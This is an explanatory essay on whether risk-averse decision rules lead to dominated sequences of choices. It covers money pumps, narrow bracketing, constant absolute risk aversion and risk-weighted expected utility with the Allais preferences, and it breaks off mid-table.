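# Do risk-averse decision rules lead to dominated sequences of choices?

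## What are risk-averse rules, and when is a sequence of choices dominated?

A decision rule is risk-averse if it sometimes ranks a safe option above a risky one that pays more on average. Householders follow such a rule when they buy insurance, and in a single choice this caution seems reasonable. But when an agent applies the rule several times in a row, choices that each look sensible can together lead to a result worse than one the agent could have had for certain.

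Suppose an agent holds a ticket that pays $1,000 if a coin lands heads next week and nothing if it lands tails. On Monday the agent pays $1 to exchange the ticket for a guaranteed $400. On Tuesday it pays another $1 to change back. The agent now has the same ticket and $2 less. It ends with $998 instead of $1,000 if the coin lands heads, and loses $2 instead of breaking even if the coin lands tails, so making no trades would have been better either way.

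An agent with one fixed ranking of the ticket and the promise would not make both trades, so the ranking must have reversed between Monday and Tuesday. If a change of taste caused the reversal, it would not count against the agent's way of handling risk. The question is whether a risk-averse rule can reverse the ranking by itself while the agent's tastes stay the same.

### Prospects, trees and plans

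A final outcome describes how things end up in every respect the agent cares about. A prospect is a set of possible final outcomes, each with a probability. For example, the ticket is a prospect with two outcomes, and the promise is a prospect with one. A decision tree represents the agent's situation as branching paths. The agent chooses the branch at a choice point, while chance determines it at a chance point, with stated probabilities. A plan specifies what to choose at every choice point that the agent can reach. Each plan has a prospect, found by multiplying the probabilities along each path the plan allows.

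The ticket case has two choice points, on Monday and Tuesday, and three plans: keep the ticket, swap once and finish with $399, or swap twice and finish with the ticket but $2 less. Neither trade looks foolish alone, and the mistake is visible only when one compares swapping twice with keeping the ticket.

Decision theorists call a series like this a money pump. By following its preferences, the agent pays for something it could have had for free. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of expected utility theory, credits the first example to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes in 1955. In it, a new professor prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate post at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant post at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. If a dean charges $20 per exchange, the professor can make three exchanges and end up with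 the original contract and $60 less. Gustafsson argues that refusing on principle to pay for any exchange does little to avoid the problem, because anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin and should be willing to give up something, however small, to get it.

The professor's preferences are cyclic and don't involve risk. Many risk-averse rules rank prospects without cycles, so a money pump against those rules has to rely on the points in the sequence where chance determines what happens next.

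### Three families of risk-averse rule

The textbook chapter *Risk* describes a choice between £100 for sure and a lottery with a 20 per cent chance of £1,000 and an 80 per cent chance of nothing. The lottery pays £200 on average, but a risk-averse agent may still take the £100. It can do so for quite different reasons, and this helps to tell the main kinds of rule apart.

Economists usually explain the refusal through the agent's utility function, which measures how much each sum is worth to it. If the function is concave, each extra pound adds less utility than the one before. Suppose £0 is worth 0 units, £100 is worth 1 and £1,000 is worth 4. The lottery's expected utility, the average of these values weighted by their probabilities, is then 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than the 1 unit from the certain £100. The agent averages in the ordinary way, so its caution comes entirely from the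 shape of its utility function.

*Risk* points out that this is a little strange as an account of caution. How fast extra money loses value seems to have nothing to do with risk, and an agent might value every pound equally and still avoid gambles. Rules in the second family capture that attitude by changing the weights instead of the values. Such an agent might treat the 20 per cent chance of winning as if it were 8 per cent, which makes the lottery worth £80 to it. Or it might consider only the average over the worst cases, say the worst half, where this lottery pays nothing. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a common measure in finance, averages over the worst cases in this way. Some weighting rules also allow Allais preferences, a widespread pattern of choices between lotteries that no utility function for money can reproduce.

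The third family is risk limits, which forbid options whose measured risk exceeds a threshold and leave the choice among the rest to another criterion. Suppose the limit allows at most a 50 per cent chance of ending with less than £100. The lottery has an 80 per cent chance of that, so the limit rules it out and only the sure £100 remains.

Agents following any of these rules turn down the lottery, but some would accept it if the prize were larger. The agent with concave utility accepts if the prize is worth more than 5 units to it. The agent that counts the chance of winning as 8 per cent accepts if the prize is more than £1,250. The agent with the limit refuses however large the prize is, because even a 20 per cent chance of a million pounds leaves an 80 per cent chance of ending below £100. The agent that averages over the worst half of cases also refuses at any prize, since no part of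 the prize falls in that half.

### Three kinds of dominance

Dominance lets us call one plan worse than another without first deciding how much risk an agent should take. To illustrate, we can compare a baseline plan with some rivals when the payoffs depend on the suit of a card drawn from a shuffled pack. Each suit has a probability of one in four.

| Plan | Clubs | Diamonds | Hearts | Spades |
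|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $10 | $20 | $30 | $40 |
| Raised | $11 | $21 | $31 | $41 |
| Shuffled | $41 | $11 | $21 | $31 |
| Patched | $40 | $10 | $20 | $35 |

Raised beats Baseline whichever card comes up. This is statewise dominance, where one plan gives a better outcome than another in every possible state of the world.

Shuffled does not beat Baseline in every state, since on a spade it pays $31 and Baseline pays $40. But it offers the same four amounts as Raised, at the same odds, so we can pair its $11 with Baseline's $10, its $21 with Baseline's $20, and so on. Shuffled has the better outcome in every pair. Equiprobable dominance means that the outcomes of two prospects can be paired at equal probabilities so that one prospect has the better outcome in every pair.

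No such pairing favours Patched, because its lowest amount, $10, beats nothing in Baseline. Patched still stochastically dominates Baseline, which means that it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every amount, and a higher chance of reaching some amount. Both plans guarantee at least $10 and give a three-in-four chance of $20 or more, but Patched gives a one-in-two chance of $35 or more, while Baseline gives only one in four.

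Statewise dominance implies equiprobable dominance, which implies stochastic dominance. An agent that picks Baseline over Shuffled can defend its choice by pointing out that it does better if the card is a spade. Picking Baseline over Raised is the hardest choice to defend, because there is no card for which Baseline does better.

Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, argues that even a very cautious agent has reason to choose the better prospect. For every outcome of that prospect that the agent would like to avoid, the worse prospect has an equally probable outcome that is worse still. For example, an agent that dreads ending with only $10 has a one-in-four chance of doing so under Baseline and no chance under Shuffled, so its dread is a reason to choose Shuffled. Gustafsson also notes that Lara Buchak, a leading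 defender of the kind of risk aversion that expected utility theory rules out, accepts stochastic dominance, which is more demanding than the equiprobable version. Her acceptance is evidence that the principle doesn't unfairly penalise caution, since a defender of unorthodox risk attitudes would have good reason to reject one that did.

Some crude measures of risk violate dominance. A limit on variance, which measures how widely outcomes spread, can forbid a coin toss between $11 and $100 while allowing a sure $10, though the toss pays more whichever way the coin lands. Such a rule fails even in a single choice. The harder cases are rules that respect dominance whenever they compare two prospects directly.

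Final outcomes have to cover everything the agent cares about, or sensible preferences can appear to breach dominance. *Risk* retells an example from the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather give it to Ben than to Abbie, but most of all she would like to toss a coin for it. If outcomes record only who gets the treat, preferring the coin breaches dominance, because giving the treat to Ben does as well as the coin when the coin favours Ben and better when it favours Abbie. But the mother cares about fairness, so for her "Abbie gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from Abbie simply being given it. The breach disappears once the outcomes include the toss.

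If outcomes could be redescribed without limit, no choice could count as an error. In the book, Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. This rules out the easiest ways to excuse a choice by redescribing its outcomes, but it requires a substantive view about what an agent may reasonably care about.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

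An agent's actions depend on both its decision rule and how it treats its own later choices. In this version of the ticket example, the agent can see the whole decision tree. On Monday it prefers $399 to the ticket. By Tuesday it will prefer the ticket, strongly enough to pay another dollar to swap back.

A naive agent re-plans at each step without predicting its later choices. On Monday it prefers a single swap to the other two plans, so it swaps. On Tuesday it compares the options that remain and pays to swap back. It ends up with the ticket less $2, the result of the plan it would have ranked last on Monday.

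A sophisticated agent takes its later choices into account when it chooses now. It predicts them by backward induction, which means reasoning from the last choice back to the first. It predicts that if it traded the ticket on Monday, it would swap back on Tuesday and end up with the ticket but $2 poorer, so it keeps the ticket.

A resolute agent carries out the plan it judged best at the start. It swaps on Monday and refuses to swap back on Tuesday, though by then it prefers the ticket, and it finishes with $399.

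Only the naive agent follows a dominated plan here. This doesn't prove that foresight is always enough to avoid one, because *Money-Pump Arguments* also contains decision trees in which sophisticated agents follow dominated plans, and resoluteness requires the agent to act on Tuesday against its preferences that day.

Experiments have not settled which type describes people best. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, a study of people whose preferences shifted over a series of decisions, found that most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and that very few were sophisticated. In *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Panaccione found that a majority were resolute, a significant minority were sophisticated, and rather few were naive or myopic. A myopic agent treats each choice as the only one it will ever make. These results differ too much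 for us to infer from human behaviour which type a rule should assume.

### The test

A plan can turn out badly without being dominated, as an exercise in *Risk* illustrates. Every year for ten years, an investor receives £100,000, which she can leave in a bank at no interest or put into a new startup that has a 20 per cent chance of repaying tenfold and otherwise fails. She does not reinvest her winnings. If she always uses the bank, she finishes with £1 million. If she always backs the startups, she finishes with £2 million on average, but there is about an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) that they all fail and she has nothing.

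An investor whose ten startups all fail has had bad luck, but her plan was not dominated, because it would have paid more than the bank in most of the ways things could have gone. The cautious plan is not dominated either, even though its average payoff is only half as high, because it guarantees £1 million and the startups have only about an 89 per cent chance of reaching that sum. Whether the cautious investor is too timid depends on how much risk she should accept, which dominance does not decide.

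Similarly, suppose the agent buys the ticket back on Tuesday because it has learned that the promised $400 may never arrive. It is $2 poorer, but it had planned to buy the ticket back only if the news was bad. If the news had been good and the coin had landed tails, it would have been $399 better off. The plan is dominated only if the agent buys the ticket back whatever it learns.

The test for a risk-averse rule is therefore whether following it at every step ever leads the agent to choose a dominated plan. The agent must know the decision tree in advance, because losing to someone better informed doesn't show that the rule is bad. The agent must also want the same things throughout, and the better plan must have been available to it at the start.

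Showing that a rule leads an agent to dominated choices takes more than showing that the agent follows one plan while preferring another that was available, which is a separate objection in the same literature. The second objection applies to the sophisticated ticket-holder, who keeps the ticket although on Monday it would rather have had $399. But its choices are not dominated, because the ticket pays $1,000 if the coin lands heads. A sequential dominance argument is an attempt to show that certain preferences are irrational because, in some series of choices, they force the agent either to follow a dominated plan or to act against its own preference between plans.

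The word "ever" in the test matters because Gustafsson holds that if a set of preferences forces an agent into irrationality in any possible situation, however unlikely, the preferences are irrational in every situation. On his view, whether an agent is rational should not depend on which choices it happens to face. He grants that the test doesn't measure how much harm the preferences are likely to do. Someone deciding whether to adopt a rule also needs to know the likely harm, and for that purpose a decision tree that almost never arises, or one that costs a penny, matters much less.

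A rule can also allow a dominated plan without requiring it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) discusses John Broome's version of the story of Abraham, whom God commands to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose that obeying God and saving Isaac are such different goods that neither is better, but they aren't equal. Abraham may then reasonably set out for the mountain and reasonably turn back at its foot. But turning back is worse than never having set out, because the journey has already damaged the trust between father and son. He wasn't required to take either step, and a further principle, such as sticking to a plan once made, could have kept him from taking both. A risk limit can leave an agent in a similar position, since it rules out some options without ranking the rest. Whether the agent ends up with a dominated plan may then depend on the criterion used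 to choose among the remaining options.

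## Does risk aversion within expected utility theory pass the test?

An agent that maximises expected utility passes the test no matter how concave its utility function is, as long as it applies the function to final outcomes and considers all its choices together. If it evaluates each choice separately, it can choose a dominated combination with almost any concave function.

### Why working backwards finds the best plan

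Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of the money it ends up with, so $400 has a utility of 20 and $100 has a utility of 10. A coin toss determines its options. If the coin lands heads, the agent can take $400 for sure or an even chance of $100 or $784. If it lands tails, the agent can take $100 for sure or an even chance of $25 or $256.

The agent starts with the later choices. After heads, the gamble is worth (10 + 28)/2 = 19 units and the $400 is worth 20, so the agent takes the $400, although the gamble pays $442 on average. After tails, the gamble is worth (5 + 16)/2 = 10.5 units, so the agent accepts it. This plan has an expected utility of ½ × 20 + ½ × 10.5 = 15.25. The other three plans are worth 15, 14.75 and 14.5, so the agent also ranks this plan first before the toss.

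The two methods agree because expected utility at the start is an average of the expected utilities at later points. If a chance point leads to n branches with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the agent's continuation on each branch has expected utility V₁ to Vₙ, then the whole plan is worth

V = p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + … + pₙVₙ.

Replacing the continuation on branch i with one whose expected utility is d higher raises V by pᵢd and doesn't change the other terms. The best plan at the start therefore can't include an inferior continuation on any branch that the agent might reach. The same reasoning applies at each choice, from the last back to the first, so the result holds for every finite tree. Ties don't affect this result, because tied continuations give the same V.

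An agent that maximizes expected utility never chooses a dominated plan. Shifting probability from worse outcomes to better ones always raises expected utility, so the agent would prefer any plan that dominated its own. The proof requires utility to increase with money but doesn't depend on the curvature of the utility function, so even a very risk-averse agent passes the test. Ties aside, it also doesn't matter whether the agent is naive, sophisticated or resolute, because if it re-planned, it would choose the plan it already has.

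The agent can ignore branches it did not reach. In the example, the possibility of $400 after heads adds 10 units to a plan's expected utility whatever the agent does after tails, so it can't affect what the agent chooses there. This reflects independence, the condition that a preference between two prospects stays the same when each is mixed with the same third prospect at the same probability.

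Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, proves a result in the opposite direction. He shows that an agent can avoid predictable regrets in every finite decision tree only if the agent's preferences rank every pair of options, contain no cycles, and satisfy independence along with a similar condition for events whose probabilities are not given. The agent must also avoid such regrets in the parts of a tree that remain after some choices have been made. A predictable regret is a mistake the agent could have noticed beforehand, not bad luck. Hammond borrows an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio because the new price, $2,228.41, seems hardly different, but then realises that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car.

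This requirement is stricter than avoiding dominated plans, and it applies to all trees at once. *Dynamic Choice and Nonexpected Utility* (1998) examines consistency within a given tree and finds that it allows somewhat more departure from expected utility. Rules that use several probability estimates at once can remain consistent in this sense, but rules that weight probabilities by the rank of the outcome can do so only if they depart from expected utility in at most one stage.

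### The same agent, one choice at a time

Now suppose the agent's utility is the logarithm of its money. It faces two choices, each with its own fair coin, and keeps the total payoff.

- Choice 1: $90 for sure, or an even chance of $50 or $150.
- Choice 2: $997 for sure, or an even chance of $950 or $1,050.

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure sum that the agent values as much as the gamble. With log utility, an even chance of a or b has a certainty equivalent of √(ab). The first gamble is worth $86.60, so an agent looking only at choice 1 takes the $90. The second gamble is worth $998.75, so an agent looking only at choice 2 turns down the $997 and gambles. It ends up with $1,040 or $1,140. If it had taken the first gamble and then the $997, it would have had $1,047 or $1,147 at the same odds.

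The reverse pair is $7 better at both the lower and the higher outcome, so it equiprobably dominates the agent's choice. It doesn't dominate statewise, because the two pairs depend on different coins. If the first coin fell badly and the second fell well, the agent would have $1,140 with its own choice and $1,047 with the reverse pair.

The log agent would not make this mistake if it evaluated the total.

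| Combination | Final outcomes | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Both sure sums | $1,087 | $1,087.00 |
| $90 and the second gamble | $1,040 or $1,140 | $1,088.85 |
| The first gamble and $997 | $1,047 or $1,147 | $1,095.86 |
| Both gambles | $1,000, $1,100 or $1,200 (chances ¼, ½, ¼) | $1,097.72 |

It would accept both gambles. Gaining or losing $50 matters a great deal to someone who will have about $100, but much less to someone who will have about $1,100. By looking at choice 1 alone, the agent acts as though it will be poor when it is about to have a thousand dollars. Economists call this narrow bracketing, which means evaluating each choice alone instead of together with the others.

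Keeping track of past winnings doesn't fully solve the problem. If the agent takes the $90 in choice 1 and counts it when it faces choice 2, it compares a certain $1,087 with an even chance of $1,040 or $1,140. It still gambles, because the gamble is worth $1,088.85 to it, and it ends up with the same dominated pair. If choice 2 comes first, the agent gambles, and with at least $950 in hand it accepts the other gamble too, which gives it the best combination. So whether it makes the mistake depends on the order of the choices, unless it also considers the money still to come.

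### Why such a pair almost always exists

The second gamble above adds $900 to each outcome of the first. For a log agent, this lowers the risk premium, the amount by which a gamble's average exceeds its certainty equivalent, from $13.40 to $1.25.

Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, prove that if adding a fixed sum to every outcome of a gamble changes its premium by more than some positive amount δ, however small, then there is a pair of independent two-option choices in which a narrow bracketer picks a dominated combination. The combination they reject is at least as good as the one they pick plus a sure δ.

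Their proof shows how to construct the pair. Call the gamble with the larger premium L, with average μ and premium π. The other gamble is L + s, where s is the fixed sum, and its premium is π′. We offer the agent a sure μ − π + ε instead of L, where ε is a tiny amount, and it accepts because the offer is slightly more than L is worth to it. We also offer a sure μ + s − π′ − ε instead of L + s, and it refuses because that offer is slightly too low. The agent is left with

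(μ − π + ε) + (L + s),

while the reverse choices would have given it

(μ + s − π′ − ε) + L.

Both totals carry the same risk, but the second is larger by π − π′ − 2ε. For the log agent, this difference can be almost $12.15, which is more than the $7 loss in the example.

Within expected utility theory, only constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), which includes risk neutrality as its limiting case, keeps each gamble's risk premium the same whatever sum is added to the gamble. With any other utility function, a narrow bracketer will choose a dominated combination in some pair of choices. The proof assumes only that the agent can rank all gambles, prefers more money to less, and has a certainty equivalent for each gamble, so it also applies to many rules that weight probabilities.

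The possible loss depends on how far the agent's utility function is from the CARA family. Rabin and Weizsäcker measure that distance in money and prove that a single pair of choices can cost the agent almost that much. For most of the usual utility functions, the distance grows without limit as the range of payoffs widens, though Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that people are less likely to bracket narrowly when the sums are very large.

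The loss can also be trivial. Suppose the log agent has $10,000 in the bank and takes it into account in each choice, but still ignores the other choice. The premium is then about 12.4 cents on the first gamble and 11.4 cents on the second, so a pair built from these gambles can cost the agent only about a penny. We also can't infer from the theorem how often an agent will meet a bad pair.

The problem also remains if an agent gives only some weight to its total. In the same paper, an agent gives weight λ to the expected utility of its total and weight 1 − λ to the sum of the expected utilities of its separate choices. If its utility function is not CARA, even with λ very close to 1 there is a pair of choices, each between a sure amount and a 50–50 gamble, in which it picks a dominated combination.

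### Do people make this mistake?

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 150 students to look at two decisions together and then make both. The first was between a sure gain of $240 (A) and a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000 (B). The second was between a sure loss of $750 (C) and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000 (D). Of the students, 84 per cent chose A and 87 per cent chose D.

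Together, A and D give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. B and C give the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, which is $10 better in each case. But 73 per cent of the students chose A and D, and only 3 per cent chose B and C. When the researchers showed the two combined gambles to another group of 86, everyone picked the better one.

They repeated the first version with 126 people and real money, dividing the amounts by 50 and picking one participant in ten to play. They added a third decision with only positive prizes so that nobody would finish with a loss. *The Framing of Decisions and the Rationality of Choice* (1980), their earlier report on this work, gives $26 as the most a player could win. Sixty per cent still chose the dominated pair.

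Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the experiment with 190 people, mostly students, at University College London. In the version with real money, A paid £2.40, B offered £10, C cost £7.50 and D risked £10. They told participants a day in advance that they would receive a £22 fee, so that losing part of it would feel like a loss. They also asked a representative sample of American households the questions, using hypothetical dollar amounts.

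| Participants | Presentation and stakes | Number | Chose A and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American students | Two decisions, hypothetical | 150 | 73% |
| North American students | Combined gambles | 86 | 0% |
| London laboratory | Two decisions, real money | 53 | 28% |
| London laboratory | Two decisions, hypothetical | 44 | 34% |
| London laboratory | Two decisions, hypothetical, 100 times larger | 48 | 54% |
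| London laboratory | Combined gambles, real money | 45 | 0% |
| US households | Two decisions, hypothetical | 88 | 66% |
| US households | Combined gambles, hypothetical | 86 | 6% |

Fewer people choose the dominated pair when they see the combined gambles, which is strong evidence of narrow bracketing because the outcomes and probabilities are the same. Another survey question fits this explanation less well. Respondents chose between nothing and an even chance of losing $500 or winning $600, and also between a sure $500 loss and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. About half chose the dominated pair when the decisions were separate, but 29 per cent still chose it when they saw the combinations. The researchers had no good explanation for this.

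They estimated that people bracketed narrowly in about 89 per cent of the survey decisions. That estimate relies on the strong assumption that everyone has the same underlying preferences. They also ran a separate check that let preferences vary in any way, as long as people preferred more money to less. They compared two groups of respondents who faced the same possible combinations, split into separate decisions in different ways, and found that broad bracketing could account for at most a third of the choices. Neither mathematical skill nor education made a significant difference to how often people chose dominated pairs.

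Most of these subjects were cautious about gains but took risks to avoid losses, unlike the log agent, which is cautious about both. The experiments are good evidence that people consider choices separately, but we need the theorem to show that an agent who is always risk-averse can choose a dominated sequence by doing so.

### Why constant absolute risk aversion escapes

A CARA agent has the utility function u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw), where w is its final wealth and a larger α means more caution. Suppose it starts with w₀ and faces two independent gambles, X and Y, meaning that the result of one carries no information about the result of the other. The expected utility of its total is

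E[u(w₀ + X + Y)] = 1 − exp(−αw₀) × E[exp(−αX)] × E[exp(−αY)].

The expectation splits into a product because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and the expectation of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expectations. When the agent chooses X, the factors for its wealth and for Y are fixed positive numbers, so its best choice is the X that minimizes E[exp(−αX)]. It can therefore ignore its wealth and any independent risk it faces elsewhere.

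We can also write this in terms of certainty equivalents. For a CARA agent, the certainty equivalent of X is

c(X) = −(1/α) ln E[exp(−αX)].

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so c(X + Y) = c(X) + c(Y) for independent gambles. Picking the option with the highest c in each choice separately therefore gives the combination with the highest c, and that combination can't be dominated.

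In the first choice above, the safe option pays $10 less than the gamble's average, and in the second it pays $3 less. An agent that chooses the dominated pair gives up $10 to avoid the first gamble but won't give up $3 to avoid the second. A CARA agent never chooses this pair, because the most it would give up to avoid a gamble, its risk premium, is the same for both. With α = 0.01 the premium is $12.01, and the agent takes both safe options. With α = 0.005 it is $6.19, and the agent takes the first gamble and the safe $997, which is the pair that dominated the log agent's choice. With α = 0.002 it is $2.50, and the agent takes both gambles.

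This protection disappears when gambles are correlated. Suppose one bet wins $100 if a coin lands heads and loses $90 if it lands tails, and a second bet on the same toss does the reverse. An agent with α = 0.01 that considers the bets separately refuses both and gains nothing. Accepting both would have gained it $10 however the coin landed, so refusing both is statewise dominated. As Rabin and Weizsäcker note, a theorem by Bruno de Finetti implies that any narrow bracketer that isn't risk-neutral will choose a dominated combination in some series of correlated gambles.

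CARA also substantially restricts an agent's preferences. The agent must be equally willing to take a $100 gamble whether it owns $1,000 or $1 million. *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) derives a stronger restriction for agents that care about at least two goods and face choices involving both risk and time. If they always value a combination at the sum of the values of its parts, they must be risk-neutral.

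### Grouping some choices together

An agent might consider some of its choices jointly and others separately. For example, a household might manage its salary and savings together but treat the rent from a flat as a separate account. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (Ke and Zhang, 2026) studies agents that group their income sources in this way. Such an agent finds the certainty equivalent of the total income in each group and adds the results.

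Adding certainty equivalents differs from adding expected utilities, which can distort choices even when there is no risk. With a strictly concave utility function, two separate payments of $1 have a higher total utility than one payment of $2 and one of nothing, though the total money is the same. The certainty equivalents add up to $2 in both cases, so any remaining failure comes from how the agent groups its risks.

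Ke and Zhang prove that when sources may be correlated, an agent of this kind always respects stochastic dominance only if it has the same preferences as an agent maximising the expected utility of its total income. When the sources are independent, it can also do so by using the same CARA function for every group. Merging groups lets the agent respect dominance across more of its income, but it can still make a dominated choice wherever risks fall into different groups that can't be merged without changing its preferences.

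Using the same function in every group matters. For example, a firm might have two traders with CARA preferences, a cautious one with α = 0.01 and a bold one with α = 0.002. The cautious trader takes a sure $90 over an even chance of $50 or $150. The bold trader takes an identical but independent gamble over a sure $97. Together they earn the firm $140 or $240 with equal probability. If they had made the opposite choices, the firm would have earned $147 or $247 at the same odds.

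*Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) identifies which preferences make this kind of delegation safe, without assuming expected utility. It shows that independent choices by several agents can never combine into a stochastically dominated result if, and only if, all the agents value gambles by the same weighted average of CARA certainty equivalents. For instance, a firm could tell both traders to calculate a gamble's certainty equivalent at α = 0.01 and at α = 0.002 and use the average of the two. This rule is not expected utility, but the value it assigns to a sum of independent gambles still equals the sum of their separate values.

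The average over the worst half of cases doesn't add up in this way, so it is unsafe to apply to each choice alone. Suppose an agent using this measure faces two separate choices between a sure $10 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. It takes the $10 both times, since the worst half of each gamble pays nothing. It then chooses between a sure $40 and a gamble that pays nothing, $100 or $200 with chances of ¼, ½ and ¼. The worst half of this gamble averages $50, so the agent takes the gamble and ends up with $20, $120 or $220. The opposite choices would have given it $40, $140 or $240 with the same chances.

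## How do rules that weight probabilities lead to a dominated plan?

An agent that weights probabilities can end up with a dominated plan even if it knows the decision tree in advance and considers all its choices together. For an expected utility maximiser, the best choice on each branch is also part of the best overall plan. This need not hold for an agent that weights probabilities, which may prefer one gamble before a coin toss and another after it, even though the toss gives no information about how either gamble will turn out.

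### How risk-weighted expected utility works

The main example is risk-weighted expected utility (REU), Lara Buchak's alternative to expected utility theory. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak 2017) introduces it with a choice between two jobs. A dull but stable job is worth 4 units of utility for certain. A start-up has a 20 per cent chance of failing (worth 1 unit), a 50 per cent chance of doing moderately well (4 units), a 29 per cent chance of doing very well (6 units) and a 1 per cent chance of being an amazing success (7 units). The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, so an expected utility maximiser narrowly prefers it.

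We can also reach 4.01 by counting upwards from the worst outcome. The start-up gives at least 1 unit for certain, an 80 per cent chance of 3 more, a 30 per cent chance of another 2, and a 1 per cent chance of another 1:

1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01.

An REU agent applies a risk function, r, to each of these chances and uses the results as weights. If r(p) = p², the weights fall to 0.64, 0.09 and 0.0001. The start-up is then worth only 3.10, so the agent takes the stable job.

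In general, we list the outcomes of a prospect from worst to best as x₁ to xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the chance of getting xᵢ or something better. Then

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, as p² is, a less likely benefit gets less weight relative to its probability, and Buchak calls an agent with such a function risk-avoidant. The agent can also have a concave utility function, which is a separate source of caution.

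REU is a rank-dependent theory, which means that the weight on an outcome depends on its place in the order from worst to best. Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman developed to describe how people actually choose, is also rank-dependent. The average over the worst half of cases is another example. It is the REU formula with money in place of utility, and with r(p) equal to 0 for p up to one half and 2p − 1 above that.

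### The Allais preferences

The most famous argument for such rules uses a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Mongin (2018), in *The Allais Paradox*, emphasises that Allais was arguing about how a rational person chooses, not describing how people behave. Suppose someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the gambles pay as follows.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
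|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| Gamble 3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, but gamble 4 to gamble 3. In the first choice, they would rather have the million than risk getting nothing. In the second, they will probably get nothing either way, so they choose the larger prize.

An expected utility maximiser can't have both preferences. On tickets 12 to 100, the two gambles in each pair pay the same, so those tickets make no difference to the comparison. On the other tickets, gamble 1 pays the same as gamble 3, and gamble 2 the same as gamble 4. In both pairs, the expected utility of the safer gamble therefore exceeds that of the riskier one by

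0.11u($1M) − 0.10u($5M) − 0.01u($0).

Whether this is positive or negative, it favours the same kind of gamble in both pairs.

An REU agent can have both preferences. Buchak's book uses r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for $0, $1M and $5M, and Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, report the resulting scores:

- Gamble 1: 1
- Gamble 2: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- Gamble 3: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
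- Gamble 4: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

In each pair, the riskier gamble has a chance of at least $1M that is one percentage point lower, but it adds a 10 per cent chance of an extra unit of utility. The extra unit adds 0.01 to the score in both pairs. But reducing the chance of at least $1M from 100 to 99 per cent lowers the score by 0.0199, while reducing it from 11 to 10 per cent lowers the score by only 0.0021.

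Other utilities also produce the Allais preferences. With r(p) = p² and $0 worth nothing, the agent has them whenever $5M is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much as $1M. The general condition is that r is convex and this ratio lies between two bounds that depend on r (Buchak 2017, *Replies to Commentators*).

People may have these preferences for other reasons. Buchak cites a small study by Adam Oliver, who offered 38 people similar choices about health. Fourteen had the Allais pattern, and seven of them gave reasons for both choices. Two of the seven gave reasons that suggest probability weighting, two seemed to shift their idea of what counted as a loss, and three did some of both. An earlier study by Kenneth MacCrimmon is better evidence that people find the cautious reasoning attractive. In his first experiment, only 40 per cent of subjects made the Allais choices, but 80 per cent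 picked the argument for them as more logical than the argument for the expected utility pattern. In a second experiment with a more qualitative presentation, 50 per cent picked the argument for the Allais choices.

### Paying twice for the same odds

Gustafsson generalises a decision tree from the decision analyst Howard Raiffa. A fair coin determines which of Allais's choices the agent faces, and the agent must pay a small fee to take the gamble it prefers.

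- If the coin lands heads, the agent can pay for gamble 1 or have gamble 2 free.
- If it lands tails, the agent can pay for gamble 4 or have gamble 3 free.

Suppose the fee lowers the utility of every outcome by 0.005. If utility rises evenly over the first million dollars, this is like losing $5,000. The fee lowers a gamble's REU by the same 0.005. After heads, gamble 1 is worth 0.995 with the fee deducted, which is more than gamble 2's 0.9901, so the agent pays. After tails, gamble 4 is worth 0.015 with the fee deducted, which is more than gamble 3's 0.0121, so the agent pays again.

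The table shows what the agent gets and what it would have got by refusing both fees.

| Coin | Ticket | Chance | Pay both times | Never pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 0.5% | $1M less fee | $0 |
| Heads | 2–11 | 5% | $1M less fee | $5M |
| Heads | 12–100 | 44.5% | $1M less fee | $1M |
| Tails | 1 | 0.5% | $0 less fee | $1M |
| Tails | 2–11 | 5% | $5M less fee | $1M |
| Tails | 12–100 | 44.5% | $0 less fee | $0 |

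If the agent never pays, it has a 5 per cent chance of $5M, a 50 per cent chance of $1M and a 45 per cent chance of nothing. If it pays both times, it has the same chances of the same prizes, less the fee. Refusing both fees therefore equiprobably dominates paying them. It doesn't dominate statewise, because if the coin lands heads and ticket 1 comes up, the agent that paid has nearly $1M and the agent that refused has nothing.

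Before the toss, the agent can see all this and agrees with it. It ranks its four plans as follows.

| Plan | Gamble after heads | Gamble after tails | REU before the toss |
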